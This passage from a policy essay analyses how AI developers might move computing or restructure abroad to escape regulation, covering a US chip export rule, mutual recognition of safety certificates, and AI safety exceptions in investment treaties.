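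These forecasts came from anonymous sources in the rule's first week. Moonshot's estimate assumes a total loss of access, but the rule allows for licences. Z.AI was already late before the rule took effect, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Even so, a company that expects to take twice as long must have depended heavily on foreign data centres.

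The countries that host these sites bear some of the cost. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese demand.

#### What it shows about offshore computing

The rule shows that a state can regulate computing in other countries if it controls the supply of chips. A Chinese developer cannot avoid the rule through the cheapest kinds of restructuring, such as setting up a Singaporean subsidiary or a Cayman holding company, because the test depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. A company that had really moved its head office, as Manus moved to Singapore, would have a better argument that the rule does not apply to it.

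Chips already abroad are harder to control. The main sanction for a data centre that keeps operating without a licence is that it may "face future export restrictions". This should worry an operator that plans to keep buying new chips more than one that can make do with what it has. The rule also does not cover chips made without American technology.

Other governments could not easily copy the rule, because none has the same control over chip supply. The United States has not used the rule for safety. If Halden trained a model in Malaysia to avoid an American safety law, the rule would not stop it, because Halden is American. To prevent this, Washington would have to make chip licences depend on whether the customer follows safety rules. It already attaches other conditions to chip sales. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) describes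 a January 2026 rule under which some sales to China qualify for case-by-case review only if the exporter meets requirements such as customer checks and safeguards on remote access.

The November rule also made it easier to escape regulation by moving model weights abroad. Morrison Foerster notes that it formally removed the category for AI model weights from the list of controlled items. That control came from a Biden-era rule that the government never enforced. The government could still act against a particular model, as it did with Anthropic in June.

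Critics object to how the government made the rule as well as to its content. The bureau stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier Chinese rentals contestable. The May guidance lets "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using their chips for now, but Holland & Knight (2026) points out that it does not define the term, which leaves operators uncertain.

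### Agreement between states

Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their scheme would succeed only if many countries adopted it. They worried that developers would otherwise move to places with less oversight. Cloud computing makes such moves easy, since a customer can switch to a data centre in another country without moving its staff. They also expected other governments to resist a system run from Washington.

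Events since then partly support them. Chinese companies moved computing abroad in response to American rules, on a scale that made Washington change the law. But they moved to get chips they could not buy at home, a much stronger reason than avoiding a safety report. No frontier developer is known to have made a comparable move to escape a safety rule. Present safety duties are cheap to meet, and most would still apply if a developer moved but kept the same customers. A strict licensing rule or a ban on large training runs would better test the fear that developers will move to escape regulation.

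The United States has also found that it can act without agreement, though doing so has drawbacks. Biden's rule would have sorted the world into tiers for chip exports, and the Trump administration dropped it after protests from industry and allies. The November rule covers fewer countries, but Stan reports that under it the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or further licence rules. These measures can keep Chinese customers out of Malaysian data centres, but they are unlikely to persuade Malaysia to adopt a safety standard of its own.

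#### Mutual recognition

Tshilidzi Marwala proposes a more cooperative approach in a United Nations University essay on governance arbitrage. He considers a single global regulator unlikely, and wants governments to agree on which risks are unacceptable, align their laws with international technical standards, and recognise each other's safety certificates. To sell a model, developers would have to keep a "governance passport", an auditable record of how they trained, tested and monitored it.

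Like the EU AI Act, the passport would still apply to a developer that moved abroad, because the developer would need it wherever it had customers. It would also help countries that can't afford to test models themselves, and smaller developers that can't pay lawyers in dozens of countries.

Mutual recognition is riskier. If twenty countries accept each other's certificates, Halden will have its model tested in the one with the easiest tests, and the other nineteen will have to let it in. European privacy law has had a similar problem, because a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country of its main European office. Many American technology companies chose Ireland, and critics complained for years that the Irish regulator was too slow to punish them. The AI Act avoids this for general-purpose models by giving enforcement to the Commission.

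Mutual recognition needs a common minimum, checks on the bodies that issue certificates, and a right to reject a certificate after a serious failure. Marwala cites the Basel Accords, a set of international banking standards, as a precedent. They set minimum levels of capital and apply to a bank's whole group, so a bank can't escape them by moving loans to a foreign subsidiary. But countries adopted them through their own laws, at different speeds and with local changes.

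The countries most likely to object are those that attract business with lighter rules, and the United States, where the White House has asked Congress for a light federal framework. Marwala himself warns that a few powerful members could dominate the technical bodies. A group of countries with large markets could start without the objectors, since developers want to sell in those markets.

### An AI safety exception in investment treaties

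A state that stops companies from avoiding its safety rules through restructuring may face a claim for compensation under an investment treaty. Denial of benefits clauses let states refuse treaty protection to some companies that restructure, but not to genuine foreign investors. A treaty exception for AI safety would protect the rules regardless of who owns the data centre.

McLaughlin finds that the vast majority of investment treaties contain no general exceptions. Those that do usually list older concerns, such as public health or "essential security interests". Some lawyers read "essential security interests" as covering only military threats. On that reading, the exception would protect a rule on military AI but not one on the use of AI to spread social unrest.

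An exception also has to cover treaty rules beyond those on fair treatment and expropriation. Some treaties bar states from requiring investors to transfer technology or use local suppliers. A duty to show source code to a government testing body, or to keep data on local servers, could breach such a rule even if it applied equally to every company.

#### Scope

AI safety is harder to define in a treaty exception than tobacco, which took only a few words to identify in the Trans-Pacific Partnership. A definition based on today's technology will soon be out of date, while a broad one could cover almost any rule about software. The safest course is probably to define the exception by the harm to be prevented, for example by covering "measures to prevent serious harm to life, health or public security from the development, theft or use of general-purpose AI models".

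This wording would cover a testing duty, a limit on training runs and a record-keeping duty for cloud companies, but not a ban meant to protect local jobs. The treaty should specify whether safety has to be the main purpose of a measure with mixed aims. Otherwise a tribunal might divide the measure into percentages, as the arbitrators did in the Devas case.

#### Who decides

Many exceptions protect only measures that are "necessary", and a tribunal decides what that means. McLaughlin sets out two readings. Under one, the tribunal weighs the harm to the investor against the value of the measure's aim. Under the other, from Continental Casualty v. Argentina, it checks whether a less restrictive measure would have given equivalent results. Both are hard to apply to AI, because countries disagree about the values and arbitrators lack the technical knowledge to judge the alternatives. Halden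 could argue that more testing would have worked as well as a ban.

The treaty could give the decision to someone else or tell the tribunal to be more deferential:

| Who decides | Possible wording | Effect on a genuine safety rule | Effect on protectionism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunal, strict test | "necessary to prevent" | Uncertain | The state will usually lose |
| Tribunal, lenient test | "reasonably related to preventing" | Usually protected | The state loses if its motive is clear |
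| The regulating state | "that it considers necessary to prevent" | Protected | Usually protected too |
| Both states | "unless both safety authorities agree" that the measure is genuine | Protected if the home state agrees | The home state can refuse |

Lawyers call the third kind self-judging. McLaughlin notes that it may be of little use to an investor facing protectionist rules, although the tribunal in LG&E v. Argentina held that a state must still act in good faith.

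The fourth option has a precedent in taxation. Under the 2012 US model treaty, an investor who calls a tax an expropriation must first refer the question to both countries' tax authorities. If they agree within 180 days that it is not an expropriation, the investor can't bring that claim. A similar filter would work well against restructuring, because Halden would need the support of the Dutch authorities, who would have little reason to defend an American company with a letterbox in Amsterdam. It would work less well against a developer from a country that sees its AI companies as national champions, because that country's government would probably refuse to block the claim.

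#### Whether to remove arbitration

An exception can work as a defence or as a bar to the claim. With a defence, the investor can still sue, and the state may have to fight the whole case before it wins, as Uruguay did against Philip Morris. The tobacco clause is a bar, so the state can have the claim dismissed at the start.

McLaughlin doesn't propose removing AI rules from arbitration. He wants to make arbitration better, and suggests three reforms:

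- States should write their promises more precisely and consider a permanent court with an appeal stage, like the one the EU has promoted.
- Treaties should refer to international AI principles, such as those the OECD adopted in 2019.
- Tribunals should make more use of expert witnesses, including joint reports by both sides' experts, and accept submissions from outside groups.

Better experts would help a tribunal decide whether a ban on large training runs was reasonable. The AI principles would help less, because they are vague enough for both sides to cite. For example, a state could cite the principle of transparency to justify a disclosure duty, and an investor could cite it to complain about a secret decision. McLaughlin himself cautions that principles are too general to settle detailed questions, and that rich Western countries wrote most of them.

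These reforms are not enough for a government worried about regulatory chill, because it would still have to pay to defend the case. Removing arbitration avoids that cost, but it leaves an investor with a legitimate complaint dependent on the host state's own courts.

#### Protectionism

Investors have good reason to fear that states would misuse an exception. McLaughlin observes that AI is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, which rewards whoever moves first and tempts governments to shield their own companies. A government could ban Halden's model, exempt a local model with the same abilities, and defend the ban as a safety measure under the exception.

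The best protection is to leave discrimination claims out of the exception. Halden could not sue over a testing duty that applied to everyone, but it could still sue if the state banned only its model. Halden's lawyers would try to present every complaint as discrimination. The treaty could limit this by requiring evidence that a comparable local company had escaped the rule, or that officials had drafted the rule to spare one. Some governments would still face cases they should not have to defend.

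#### The other treaties

Even a well-drafted exception in one treaty would not protect a state from claims under its older ones. States have addressed a similar problem in taxation with an OECD convention, which countries began signing in 2017. It changes many bilateral tax treaties at once and includes a test against arrangements made mainly to obtain a treaty's benefits. The convention applies to a treaty only if both countries have joined it and listed that treaty. A similar convention for investment treaties would have the same limit, and a country that attracts holding companies would have little reason to list its treaties.

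Without anyone else's agreement, governments can also avoid making specific promises to AI investors. McLaughlin cites El Paso v. Argentina, in which the tribunal refused to treat a president's political statement as a commitment, but a letter to one company is riskier for the state. Governments can also require developers to disclose their owners and report every change. In Genin v. Estonia, a case about a cancelled banking licence, the tribunal took into account that the bank had refused to tell regulators who ultimately owned its parent company. A tribunal could likewise hold it against Halden if it hid its Dutch company from the regulator. If Halden reported the company, the state would know when the restructuring took place and could object before any dispute arose.
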